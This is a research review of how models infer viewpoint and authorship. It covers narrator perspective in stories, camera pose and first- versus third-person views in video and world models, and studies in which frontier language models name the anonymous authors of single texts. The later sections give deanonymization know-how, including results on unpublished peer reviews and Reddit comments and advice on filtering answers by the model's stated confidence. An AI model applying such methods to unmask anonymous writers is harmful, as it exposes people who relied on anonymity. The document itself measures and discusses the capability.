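| Suri-i-ORPO | 0.236 | 0.225 |

GPT-5's rate is about one detected error per three million words. These 2025 models therefore seem to keep the narrator's person stable, since a switch from "I" to "she" would be easy to detect.

The figures are much weaker evidence about the narrator's knowledge. The checker extracts suspicious passages and compares them in pairs, which works well if a character has blue eyes in one chapter and brown eyes in another. But if Jonas is the narrator and reports Marta's secret fear as a fact, the error is that he knows it, and there may be no other sentence that contradicts it. Li and colleagues have a separate category for contradictions in what characters know, but the rate they publish combines these with errors about memories, skills and abilities. *ConWriter* (2026) adds that counting errors per word can make long stories look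 better, because a few errors are spread over more text.

To keep a character's viewpoint consistent, a model also has to update it when the character's values change. *CLASH* tested whether models do this. When a character had switched completely from one value to another, models judged the character's current view correctly in 76 to 99% of cases. When a character had come to hold both values equally, the correct answer for the current view was "ambiguous", and accuracy was on average 43 percentage points lower than for the earlier view. Models also often missed "ambiguous" answers for characters who had never changed, so they seem to struggle more with ambivalence than with change.

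A direct test of whether a model limits a narrator to what the narrator could know would have it write several chapters narrated by a character who misses a crucial event, then check whether the narrator ever uses information about the event without having had a way to learn it. There appears to be no published test of this kind for long stories.

Researchers have trained many probes for genre but seem to have trained none for narrative viewpoint. In the nearest evidence, Wang and colleagues found that first-person and third-person opinions shifted a model's activations in nearly perpendicular directions, and that first-person opinions caused larger shifts in the deepest layers. These directions may reflect the difference between the user and other people as much as that between "I" and "they".

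A probe could identify grammatical person just by detecting the word "I", so a better test would be whether it can tell a limited third-person narrator from an all-knowing one. Researchers could write each story with both kinds of narrator, train the probe on some stories and test it on others. They could also end each text before the first sentence that reveals another character's thoughts, so that the probe could not rely on that sentence.

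## How video and world models infer the camera's viewpoint

A video shows only what its camera can see, so to continue a clip, a model has to infer the camera's pose (its position and orientation in three-dimensional space) and how that pose changes from frame to frame. It also has to infer whose view the camera shows. A camera moving down a street at head height may show what a walker sees, follow a few steps behind a walker, or move independently of anyone in the scene.

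Knowing whose view the camera shows matters most in world models, which here means video models that generate the next frames in response to a user's actions. If a man stands in the middle of the frame with his back to the camera and the user presses "forward", he may be the character the user controls, who should start walking, or a stranger the user is about to overtake.

### How a video reveals the camera's movement

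When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects cross the frame faster than distant ones. When it turns on the spot, everything crosses at about the same speed. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMark*, a benchmark for world models, use this difference to tell the two movements apart. For small movements, the horizontal speed u of a point in the picture is

u = f · s / Z − f · ω

Here f is the focal length of the lens, s is the camera's sideways speed, Z is the distance to the point and ω is the camera's turning speed. With a focal length of 1, moving the camera sideways by 0.1 shifts a lamp post at distance 2 by 0.05 and a building at distance 20 by 0.005. Turning the camera by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, shifts both by 0.05.

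Sideways speed and distance appear in this formula only as a ratio, so doubling the speed and every distance leaves the video unchanged. A slow tour of a doll's house can look the same as a faster tour of a real one. The video alone therefore shows how the camera turns and which way it travels, but judging how far it travels requires other cues, such as the usual height of a door.

Such cues help a video model predict the next frames. If the lamp post has been sliding left faster than the building, it should keep doing so. A network that tracks the camera's movement can predict this, so training may teach it to track camera pose even without pose measurements.

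### Reading camera pose from activations

In *AC3D*, Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024) looked for camera pose in a video diffusion model with 11.5 billion parameters. The model had learned to generate videos from text and had no input for camera positions. They used 1,000 clips of 49 frames each from RealEstate10K, a collection of property videos annotated with each clip's camera path. The model had not seen this collection in training.

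They added noise to the clips at eight levels, the highest being pure noise, and recorded the activations in each of the model's 32 transformer blocks. For every combination of block and noise level, they trained a linear probe on 900 clips and tested it on the other 100. Each probe predicted three angles and three coordinates per frame, or 294 numbers per clip.

The lowest errors among these 256 probes were about 0.025 for rotation and 0.48 for translation, the change in the camera's position. If the rotation error is an angle in radians, as is usual, 0.025 is about 1.4 degrees. A video doesn't fix the scale of a scene, so researchers normalise the camera paths before comparing them, and the translation error can't be converted into metres.

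Another experiment in *AC3D* gives a rough baseline. Bahmani and colleagues generated videos without camera instructions and compared the resulting camera paths with arbitrary target paths, using the same two measures. The errors were about 0.19 for rotation and 0.59 for translation. Compared with this baseline, the probes predicted the camera's orientation very well but its position only moderately well. The comparison is loose because the baseline figures also include errors from the software that estimated the camera paths from the generated videos.

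Probe accuracy began to rise around block 9 and was highest in blocks 13 to 21. This pattern partly controls for the possibility that a probe could do fairly well by learning the typical path of a camera through a house. Probes on the early blocks could have learned that path too, but they did worse, so the middle blocks must make the camera pose in the particular clip easier to read.

Bahmani and colleagues think that the model's early blocks estimate the camera's pose and that later blocks use it to render the rest of the scene from that viewpoint. Their evidence that the later blocks use the pose is indirect. When they added camera control to the model, feeding the desired camera path into all 32 blocks instead of the first 8 didn't make the videos follow it more closely, and visual quality was about 10% worse. The added input may have interfered with pose information already in the later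 blocks, though a probe alone can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects.

### Depth in an image model

An earlier study, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), found a simpler kind of scene geometry in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures without any depth information. The researchers generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617 after removing offensive, distorted and flat ones. They then labelled the images with two existing programs, one that estimated how far away each part of the scene was and one that outlined the most prominent object.

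Linear probes tried to predict these labels from the model's activations at each step. For the object, Chen and colleagues measured the match between the predicted and the labelled outline with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 · area of overlap / (predicted area + labelled area)

A perfect match scores 1. The depth score is the typical size of the error. For comparison, the table includes a version of the network with random parameters and the separate network that compresses images for Stable Diffusion and turns the result back into pixels. This second network's activations depend only on what the partly denoised picture contains.

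| Activations from | Object outline (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained model, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Compression network, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Compression network, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random network, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

After five steps, the picture was still mostly noise. The compression network's activations contained almost no information about the layout, but the trained model's activations already represented it nearly as well as they would at the end. In one example, a hotel room, the depth-estimation program could detect the layout only from step 11 onwards. The model had therefore determined which parts of the scene were near and which were far well before this was visible in the picture.

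Chen and colleagues also changed the activations during the first five steps so that the probe would place the main object 90 to 120 pixels away, both horizontally and vertically, in a 512-pixel-wide image. The object in the finished image tended to move with it. The median Dice coefficient between the new outline and the intended one was 0.69, against a baseline of 0.46. Changing the depth map in the same way reduced the median depth error from a baseline of 1.02 to 0.63. The model therefore uses these representations when it generates the image.

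A depth map gives distances from a single fixed viewpoint, whereas the probes in *AC3D* had to estimate the camera's pose along a path. But the same information helps with both because the formula for camera movement depends on the distance to each point.

### Why camera movement settles early

The layout of a video also takes shape early. Bahmani and colleagues generated 200 videos in 80 denoising steps each and sorted them by hand according to whether the camera moved, the subjects moved, or both. They saved the model's current estimate of the finished video at every step and measured how much of its motion was slow and smooth and how much was quick.

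Videos with a moving camera had much more slow movement than videos in which only the subjects moved, and about the same amount of quick movement. After the first tenth of denoising, slow movement had reached about 84% of its final strength, while quick movement was not well formed until about 40% of the way through. In one video, the camera movement was complete after the first tenth, but the people's hand movements were still changing at the halfway point. The 84% figure measures camera movement only indirectly, because subjects can move slowly too.

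The early start is probably because a moving camera shifts the entire frame in a coordinated way, leaving traces across so many pixels that they can remain detectable through noise that would completely hide a hand. When the model generates a video from text, it has no existing camera to infer. The first steps establish a camera movement, and the later steps have to fit it, just as the opening words of a generated police report constrain the rest.

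Based on this finding, Bahmani and colleagues concentrated the camera instructions on the early, noisy steps, which made generated videos follow the requested path about 30% more closely.

### Imposing a camera movement on five video models

In *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models*, Hou and Rupprecht (2026) also intervened early in denoising, but left the models unchanged. They call their method a probe, but it imposes a camera movement and measures how the model responds, rather than reading anything from activations.

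The method starts from the model's rough estimate of the finished frames. A separate program estimates the distance D(u) to each point u in the picture, which places the point in three-dimensional space:

p = D(u) · K⁻¹u

K describes the lens. If the camera then rotates by R and moves by t, the point should shift in the picture by

shift = Π(K(Rp + t)) − u

where Π projects the scene back onto a flat picture. Hou and Rupprecht shift every point of the estimate accordingly during the first fifth of denoising. The model does the rest, including filling in the areas that the movement uncovers.

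The researchers tested five models that generate video from an image: HunyuanVideo-1.5, two versions of Wan2.2, LTX-2.3 and CogVideoX1.5. With guidance, most could produce much stronger camera movement than they had from written instructions, with only a small loss of quality. Even when the guidance treated everything in the scene as equally far away, the camera still moved about as intended, although the pictures looked worse. These models apparently need only a rough hint of the movement to complete it.

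The five models shared several biases. When Hou and Rupprecht imposed a rotation, much of the resulting movement was translation. Their measure of this leakage was 6.04 for rotation into translation and 1.08 for the reverse. *WorldMark* found a similar imbalance in some world models, which followed commands to move almost perfectly but barely responded to commands to turn. These findings are compatible with those of *AC3D*, whose probes read rotation better than translation, because recognising a turn in an existing video is a different task from generating one.

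Horizontal movements also worked better than vertical ones. They increased a standard measure of motion by 111%, compared with 42% for vertical movements, and reduced quality slightly less. Hou and Rupprecht point out that cameras in real videos move horizontally more often than vertically. The models may have learned a higher prior probability for horizontal movement, although nobody has checked this against their training data.

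If the imposed movement was too strong, the amount of motion fell again because the models replaced the smooth movement with an abrupt jump to a different view or scene. Perhaps very large changes between neighbouring frames come from cuts more often than from fast camera movement. The models would then be switching between two plausible sources for the video, from a continuous shot to an edited film.

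### Three kinds of view

Two videos can have the same camera path but show the scene from different points of view. A disembodied first-person view shows only the surroundings. An embodied first-person view also shows something that belongs to the viewer, such as a hand, a tool or the bonnet of a car. A third-person view shows the acting figure from outside, usually from behind. The same command should have a different result in each view.

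| | Disembodied first-person | Embodied first-person | Third-person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | The camera advances | The camera advances, and the hand or tool stays in front of it | The figure walks forward and the camera follows |
| Look left | The camera turns on the spot | The camera turns on the spot, along with the hand or tool | The camera swings around the figure |
| Move forward into a wall | Unclear: a walker would stop, but a free-floating camera might not | The camera stops | The figure stops |

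*WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for world models, takes these differences into account. The movement keys control the camera in first-person scenes and the figure in third-person scenes, where the camera should orbit the figure when the user looks around. If the camera is three metres behind the figure, a quarter turn moves it along an arc of about 4.7 metres, whereas a first-person camera would turn without changing position. A model that mistakes the view will therefore get the camera's path wrong even if it turns the camera by the correct angle.

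About 180 of the 289 test cases in WBench are first-person and 110 are third-person. A subject is visible in 194 cases, including all the third-person ones, so roughly 85 of the first-person cases must be embodied, meaning that they also show a subject. The models navigated first-person scenes more easily. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the keys controlling the camera directly in first person, whereas in third person the model has to control the camera and the figure together.

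### Does the figure stay in view?

In *WorldRoamBench*, Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of third-person views. They gave world models a first frame and a sequence of key commands, then examined the 10 to 60 seconds of video that followed. W, A, S and D are commands to move forward, left, back and right, and I, J, K and L are commands to look up, left, down and right. The first frames show natural, urban and indoor scenes and come from the web and earlier benchmarks. The researchers edited them with an image generator, sometimes to turn a first-person picture into a third-person one or the reverse.

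Of the 1,006 test cases, 476 are third-person, and only five of the twelve models support such scenes. The control rate is the share of third-person cases in which a program could follow the figure through the video.

| Model | Developer | Control rate | Cases passed, out of 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Oyster | Alibaba | 96% | 459 |
| Genie 3 | Google DeepMind | 84% | 399 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | Ant Group | 54% | 256 |
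| HY-World 1.5 | Tencent | 40% | 189 |
| LingBot-World | Ant Group | 36% | 169 |

To calculate the rate, the program outlines the figure in every twentieth frame and draws a box around it. It then compares each box with the one before:

match = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

A pair of boxes passes if the match is at least 0.4, and a video passes if at least 90% of its pairs do. A figure that stays the same size can therefore shift sideways by up to 43% of its width between two samples and still pass. Twenty frames last 1.25 seconds in LingBot-World's videos and 0.83 seconds in Happy Oyster's, so LingBot-World's figures have more time to move. But frame rate cannot explain the ranking, because HY-World 1.5 has the same frame rate as Happy Oyster and passed fewer than half as many cases.

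The control rate measures whether the figure remains trackable, which depends on more than inferring the viewpoint. A model may correctly treat a scene as third-person and still fail because the figure dissolves or suddenly changes size. In principle, a video could also pass if the figure ignored every command and stood still, although Xu, Sui and colleagues checked the speed of the movements and found no such mismatch between command and movement. A more specific measure of viewpoint inference would count the videos in which the camera moves on without the figure, as it would if the model had mistaken a third-person frame for a first-person one.

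HY-World 1.5 and the two LingBot-World models have no setting to choose between first and third person. The view in their videos must therefore come from the input, above all the first frame, and from what the models learned in training. Xu, Sui and colleagues report that HY-World kept control of the figure mainly in scenes that looked like video games, though they don't give separate rates for games and realistic scenes. This pattern would make sense if the model used visual style as a cue to whether the figure is the player's character. In game footage, a figure seen from behind at the centre of the frame usually is, while in a video of a real street it is more likely to be a passer-by.

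The high rates of Happy Oyster and Genie 3 are weaker evidence of inference. Their internal design is not public, and Xu, Sui and colleagues suspect that the developers optimised them specifically for third-person control. Genie 3 also received written descriptions of the scene and the character along with the first frame, which gave it part of the context.

#### Controlling the camera without controlling the figure

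WBench shows that a model can move the camera accurately and still fail to keep the figure in view. Its perspective consistency score measures how steady the figure's position in the frame is, and penalizes frames where the figure is missing. HY-World 1.5 had the best navigation score of all 20 models, 87.5 out of 100, but scored only 62.5 for perspective consistency. Matrix-Game 3.0 scored 83.5 for navigation and 13.3 for perspective consistency. Across all the models, the two scores were almost unrelated.

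LingBot-World's results on the two benchmarks seem to conflict. It had the highest perspective consistency in WBench, at 90.9, but the lowest control rate in WorldRoamBench. This may be partly because its WBench videos often hardly moved, and it is easy to keep a figure in place in a video that barely changes. Its scene consistency score fell from 92.7 to 67.1 under a version of the measure that penalises static clips. WorldRoamBench's videos are also longer, which leaves more time for the figure to disappear.

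Neither benchmark isolates the effect of the viewpoint, because their first-person and third-person cases differ in other ways too. *WorldMark* comes closer. It has 50 scenes, half realistic and half stylised, and an image generator produced a matching third-person version of each first-person picture. However, a vision-language model chose five plausible command sequences separately for each picture, so the two versions of a scene may come with different commands.

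### Walls and held objects

If a model infers whose view the camera shows, that should affect whether the camera passes through solid objects, as well as the path it takes. A person can't walk through a wall, but the camera in an architectural animation often moves through one. Xu, Sui and colleagues noticed that in the same first-person scene in Genie 3, the camera passed through walls and other solid objects less often when a held object, such as a cup or a weapon, was visible. Describing the first-person subject as human in the text did not fully remove the difference.

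The cup may be a cue that the video is filmed from a person's viewpoint, and in most such videos, walls stop the camera. A frame without the cup could come from either a person walking or a free-floating camera. Xu, Sui and colleagues similarly conclude that whether Genie 3 treats objects as solid depends partly on visual patterns in its training data, and not only on an understanding of physics.

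The effect could also have a narrower cause. First-person games usually show a weapon or a hand, and their software stops players from walking through walls. The model may have learned how these games look and behave without learning any general link between bodies and obstacles. A cup is less typical of these games than a weapon, so testing the two separately would help distinguish these explanations. Xu, Sui and colleagues give no figures for the effect.

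Their scores for mechanics show the same trend. These scores are the percentage of cases in which collisions, solid obstacles, soft ground and gravity had plausible effects.

| Model | First-person | Third-person |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 61.5 | 70.7 |
| Happy Oyster | 45.5 | 52.1 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 3.8 | 41.0 |
| LingBot-World | 3.8 | 35.0 |

All five models did better with a visible figure, and the three open models did far better. But this was not a controlled comparison. The scenes differed, and the third-person scores include only videos in which the figure remained trackable. The researchers also judged first-person videos mainly by the reconstructed path of the camera, but had a vision-language model inspect the critical moments in third-person videos. These differences probably explain some of the gap.

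### When the text and the image disagree

The held-object effect suggests that a picture can outweigh a description. The conflict is stronger when the image shows one viewpoint and the text asks for another. In *Exo2EgoSyn*, Mahdi, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave the video generator Wan2.2 a picture of a person seen from the outside and a prompt for a video from that person's own viewpoint. The generated video kept the outside view. The paper illustrates this with an example and doesn't report a failure rate, but the researchers found that ordinary further training did not remove the tendency.

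When given an image of a person and a prompt asking for that person's view, a video model may keep the image's original viewpoint instead. One proposed explanation is that the training data consist of separate videos, each normally filmed from one camera at a time, so the frames after a given image almost always continue from the same viewpoint. The image is also used as the first frame of the generated video, which strengthens this tendency. To satisfy the prompt, the model would have to cut away from that frame immediately or move the camera into the person's head.

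WBench tests the same conflict with a larger set of models. In 61 turns, the text instruction is to change the view, for instance from third person to first person or from one character to another. Each new clip starts from the last frame of the previous one, so the starting image always shows the old view. A turn counts as successful only if the view visibly changes, the new view is of the requested type, and its composition is right for that type.

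The nine text-driven models succeeded in 31% of these turns on average. Kling 3.0 and Wan 2.7 did best, with 55% each, and Kairos 3.0 did worst, with 13%. The same models averaged 63 out of 100 on instructions to change something in the scene and 59 on instructions to make the subject act, but those tests are easier because they award partial credit. The results for Kling and Wan show that text can sometimes override the image's viewpoint. It is unclear how much of the remaining failure comes from the starting frame, because every condition in the test includes one.

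Hou and Rupprecht's results suggest that the weakness lies partly in how the models take in text. Written requests for camera movement were only moderately effective in the models they tested, but those models could produce the movement once the researchers shifted the picture directly. A model that ignores a request for another viewpoint may therefore still be able to generate it.

### Explicit viewpoint controls

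Developers who need a particular view can supply it instead of leaving the model to infer it, most simply by naming it in the text prompt. WBench gives every model it tests a prompt that specifies the perspective and the subject, so its third-person scores do not measure what the models would infer from the image alone.

A more precise method is to add a separate control module. In *AC3D*, a small network takes the desired camera path as input and adds its output to the first eight blocks of the video model, whose parameters stay fixed. This reduced the rotation error of generated videos from about 0.19 to 0.035, and the translation error from 0.59 to 0.36. The module specifies where the camera goes but not whose view it is, so the same path could belong to a walker or to a camera that follows one.

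Mahdi and colleagues used the video model Wan2.2 to generate first-person video from outside views, relying on its strong tendency to continue from its starting image. Their data came from Ego-Exo4D, a collection of activities filmed both by four fixed cameras around a person and from the person's own viewpoint. They trained another network to take the first frames of the four outside videos and predict, in compressed form, the first frame the person would see. Wan2.2 then received this prediction as its starting image and continued from the right viewpoint. Further modules gave it the four outside videos and the movement of the person's head. In tests on bicycle repair, basketball, resuscitation training and Covid testing, the generated videos were somewhat closer to the real first-person recordings than a baseline system's videos were.

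Even when a video model receives explicit camera instructions, it learns how to interpret them from its training data. RealEstate10K, the usual source of videos with known camera paths, shows mostly motionless rooms. Bahmani and colleagues suspected that models trained on it learn to keep the scene still whenever they receive a camera instruction, since the two almost always occur together. They added 20,000 videos of moving subjects filmed with a stationary camera, so the camera path was known without measurement. This restored much of the lost movement in the generated scenes and kept camera control about as precise as before.

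## How language models infer who wrote a text

An author is a much narrower context than a genre. If a million people are equally likely to have written a text, it must supply about 20 bits of evidence to make one of them as probable as all the others combined, which is only 0.16 bits per word for a 125-word text. The preceding words surely predict the next token better than the writer's identity does, although *Truesight*, an essay named after an informal term for the ability to infer who wrote a text, argues that identity is the best predictor.

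A model can predict a writer's next words without knowing the writer's name. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, a network learned to distinguish the types of author even though the articles were unsigned. To name a person, a model must also have connected that person's writing with the name, for instance through bylines. A model that can't name an author may still have inferred a good deal about them.

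### A journalist's unpublished drafts

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted unpublished drafts into several chatbots and asked who had written them. As Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the writer from 125 words about a political television series, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other commentators. Opus 4.7 also recognised Piper from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay written 15 years earlier, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. The results were the same on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's programming interface (API), so account information is unlikely to explain them. The columnist Megan McArdle then tried an unpublished science fiction novel, and Claude needed 1,132 words to identify the writer, according to FlowingData's *writing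 style as your digital fingerprint* (2026).

The method failed on Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. Several of the wrong guesses were mutual friends, so the model had apparently recognised the social circle but not the person. *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* describes a similar pattern. In many of its experiments, nearly all the model's guesses were either the essay's author or one of two other users of the same web forum, all three from Finland or Estonia. The model seemed to give the author a lower prior than the other two, but the evidence in the text often overcame it.

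Other people who repeated the test got mixed results. One reader of The Argument kept getting wrong names, most of them from a list of favourite writers in the reader's own chatbot settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Another reader suggested that Piper is known for asking models this question, which would raise the prior for Piper whenever someone asks it. Some users succeeded only with texts on topics they were publicly associated with, and some found that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused or failed where 4.7 had succeeded.

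### One text and no list of candidates

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues ran a far larger test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). A model received a single text and had to name its author, list the features that pointed to that person and state its confidence. It had no web access, tools, candidate list or writing samples. The table shows how often each model named the right person, as a percentage of the texts it answered. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are versions of Anthropic's Claude.

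| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 |
| New papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 |
| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
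| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| New public peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. The ICML scores allow for abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and requiring an exact match lowers Fable 5.2's score to 50.2%. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged about half of the public reviews as AI-written. Without those, Fable 5.2's score on public reviews rises to 39%, and on reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals it reached 78%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model tested, scored below 8% on every kind of text.

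A model might score well because it saw the same texts with their authors' names during training. This is very unlikely for the two sets of unpublished reviews, since the reviewers' identities never became public. The other texts all appeared online after Opus 5.5's release, so that model cannot have trained on them. Fable 5.2 came out after the texts did, so the control is slightly weaker for that model. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but such cutoffs generally cover only the first phase of training, so it could have seen the texts in a later phase. Both models may still know other texts by the same people, which is presumably how they recognise the writers.

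The study also helps explain why informal repeats of Piper's test disagreed. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, its overall accuracy ranged only from 29.9% to 31.1%. It was right every time on 25% of the comments, wrong every time on 63%, and inconsistent on the remaining 12%. Someone whose writing is in that last group could get a right or a wrong answer from a single attempt.

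How the model was asked made a much larger difference. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer for 181 of 500 sampled Reddit comments when it received the full prompt through the API. A one-line question through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, produced only 22 correct names and 443 refusals, most of which mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person. A refusal or failed attempt in one product is therefore poor evidence that the model can't recognise the writer.

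### Familiarity, effort and confidence

Accuracy depends most on how familiar the author is to the model. Desai and colleagues measured this familiarity by giving a model only a name or username and asking for a rating from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 92% of the stories by authors it rated as well known, 20% of those by moderately familiar authors and none of the 91 by unknown authors.

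Self-ratings are an unusual measure, but they agree with outside evidence. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 2% of comments by Redditors who had posted nothing else in the same forum over a year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% for those with more than 500. It recognised every story by an author with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads. One model's self-ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, so they must partly reflect how much the person has published.

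The familiarity ratings predicted identification better than the outside measures did. In pairs of Reddit accounts where Opus 5.5 identified only one, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time and the higher posting activity 78% of the time. For ICML reviewers, the number of papers and citations hardly predicted Fable 5.2's success. A somewhat better predictor, with a correlation of 0.31, was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public training collection.

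More reasoning before the answer improved accuracy most for authors about whom the model had little information. The table gives Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit comments at three effort settings.

| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 71% | 85% |
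| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 89% |

The second row is based on only 19 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Among accounts with valid answers at both the lowest and highest settings, the figure rises from 8% to 44%. Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones. Models can recall a well-known author without such reasoning, and they have almost no information to recall about an unknown one.

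The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for some models but not for others. On the four kinds of new text combined, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Its other answers must have been correct only about 7% of the time. Only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 80% or more. Among answers with a stated confidence of 25% or more, about half of Gemini 4 Argon's were correct, compared with 7% of DeepSeek's. Someone using Fable 5.2 to identify an anonymous author could therefore ignore its low-confidence answers and rely on the rest, which makes the threat to anonymity greater than its average accuracy suggests.

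Longer stories were also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Identifying Piper from 125 words was an exceptional case, made possible by the many columns Piper has published.

### Style, subject and other clues

A model can name the right writer without recognising their style, because subject matter, place of publication and remarks about the writer's life can all narrow down the candidates. Plot and character names did the same for the probes trained on novels.

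Language models can often identify an author of a research paper largely from its subject matter. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled human-written and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each paper's problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases when given five keywords, and in 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it succeeded in 76%. This last increase can't be attributed to style alone, because the full text also contains detailed methods and citations, often to the authors' own work.

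Peer reviews are a better test because the reviewer didn't choose the topic. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer in 28% of cases from the review, compared with 2% from the reviewed paper's title and abstract. Reviewers sometimes reveal their identity by citing their own papers. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of the 106 public reviews with such citations, but still did so in 17% of the others.

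The venue where a text appears narrows down who could have written it. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers, its accuracy at identifying who wrote each of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and the model identified about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have found. A forum may narrow down the candidates in a similar way. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum on the programming language C++ and 13% in one on anthropology, although the developers may also have trained it on more text about programming.

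Paraphrasing separates wording from content more directly. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning, and measured the effect on Opus 5.5's accuracy.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Public reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
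| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

Wording seems to matter most in the private reviews and least in papers, where the research itself points to the authors. However, the drop in recognition after rewriting doesn't measure the effect of style alone. A rewrite may preserve some of a writer's habits, such as the order of their arguments, and may also blur telling details. Rewritten text also tends to read as machine-written, which can make a model less likely to name any human author. Opus 5.5 still recognised most stories by authors it rated very familiar, identifying 32 of 34 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

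The models' explanations usually mention both style and content. For a review from *Nature Sustainability*, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist position on economic growth, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. For a story by Joyce Carol Oates, it cited clipped sentences without subjects and menacing speech without quotation marks. For ICML reviews, explanations of correct answers more often mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, while explanations of wrong answers tended to mention the review's format.

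The explanations a model gives for naming an author may not describe how it reached its answer. A fact-check by Gemini 4 Argon supported 96% of the checkable claims in a large sample of these explanations, but a model can still add a true statement about an author after it has chosen the name. Piper found many of Claude's justifications absurd even when the name was right, such as the claim that effective altruists famously love the film in the review.

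### Which laboratory's model wrote a text

The author of a text may also be a language model, in which case it's easy to hold the subject constant. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same briefs, then asked other models to name the source. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory 99.8% of the time, and Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98%. For the other eight laboratories, the figures were 35%, 20% and 12%, respectively.

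An answer of "Anthropic" is unreliable despite the near-perfect scores. Fable 5.2 gave that answer for 587 texts, but only about half of them came from Anthropic. The rest came from laboratories that it often failed to recognise. The model can distinguish the three large developers from one another, but it also assigns many unfamiliar texts to them.

Some of these errors probably reflect real similarities in style. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 to its developer, Moonshot, but attributed nearly all of those by the later Kimi K3 to Anthropic. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained K3 on data from an Anthropic model. A separate comparison of common words, punctuation and sentence length also placed K3 closest to a Claude model. In such a case, the attribution identifies the most plausible source of the style rather than the program that produced the text.

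Exact versions were much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the right version for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Its training data presumably included little labelled output from the newer models.

The same study found that leading models can tell human prose from AI prose. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. The smaller models that Laubrock tested could not make this distinction in their answers, although probes found it in their activations.

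### Recognising an author and adapting to one

Each of these results comes from asking a model a direct question. In ordinary use, nobody asks a model who is writing, and the ability to answer doesn't show that the model adjusts its replies to that person without being asked. Desai and colleagues showed that a model's knowledge of an author can shape text on request. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments imitating the user. It later recognised the intended user from at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts that it both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that met neither condition. But here too the prompt supplied the name and asked for the imitation.

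*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term "implicit personalisation" for when a model, without being asked, infers a user's background from the prompt and changes its response accordingly. Researchers have tested this more for broad traits, such as age and gender, than for individual identity.

In one such test, *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that language models taking spoken questions accurately classified speakers' gender, but their answers largely showed the same preferences as their answers to written questions with no information about the speaker. The models adapted readily when explicitly told the speaker's gender.

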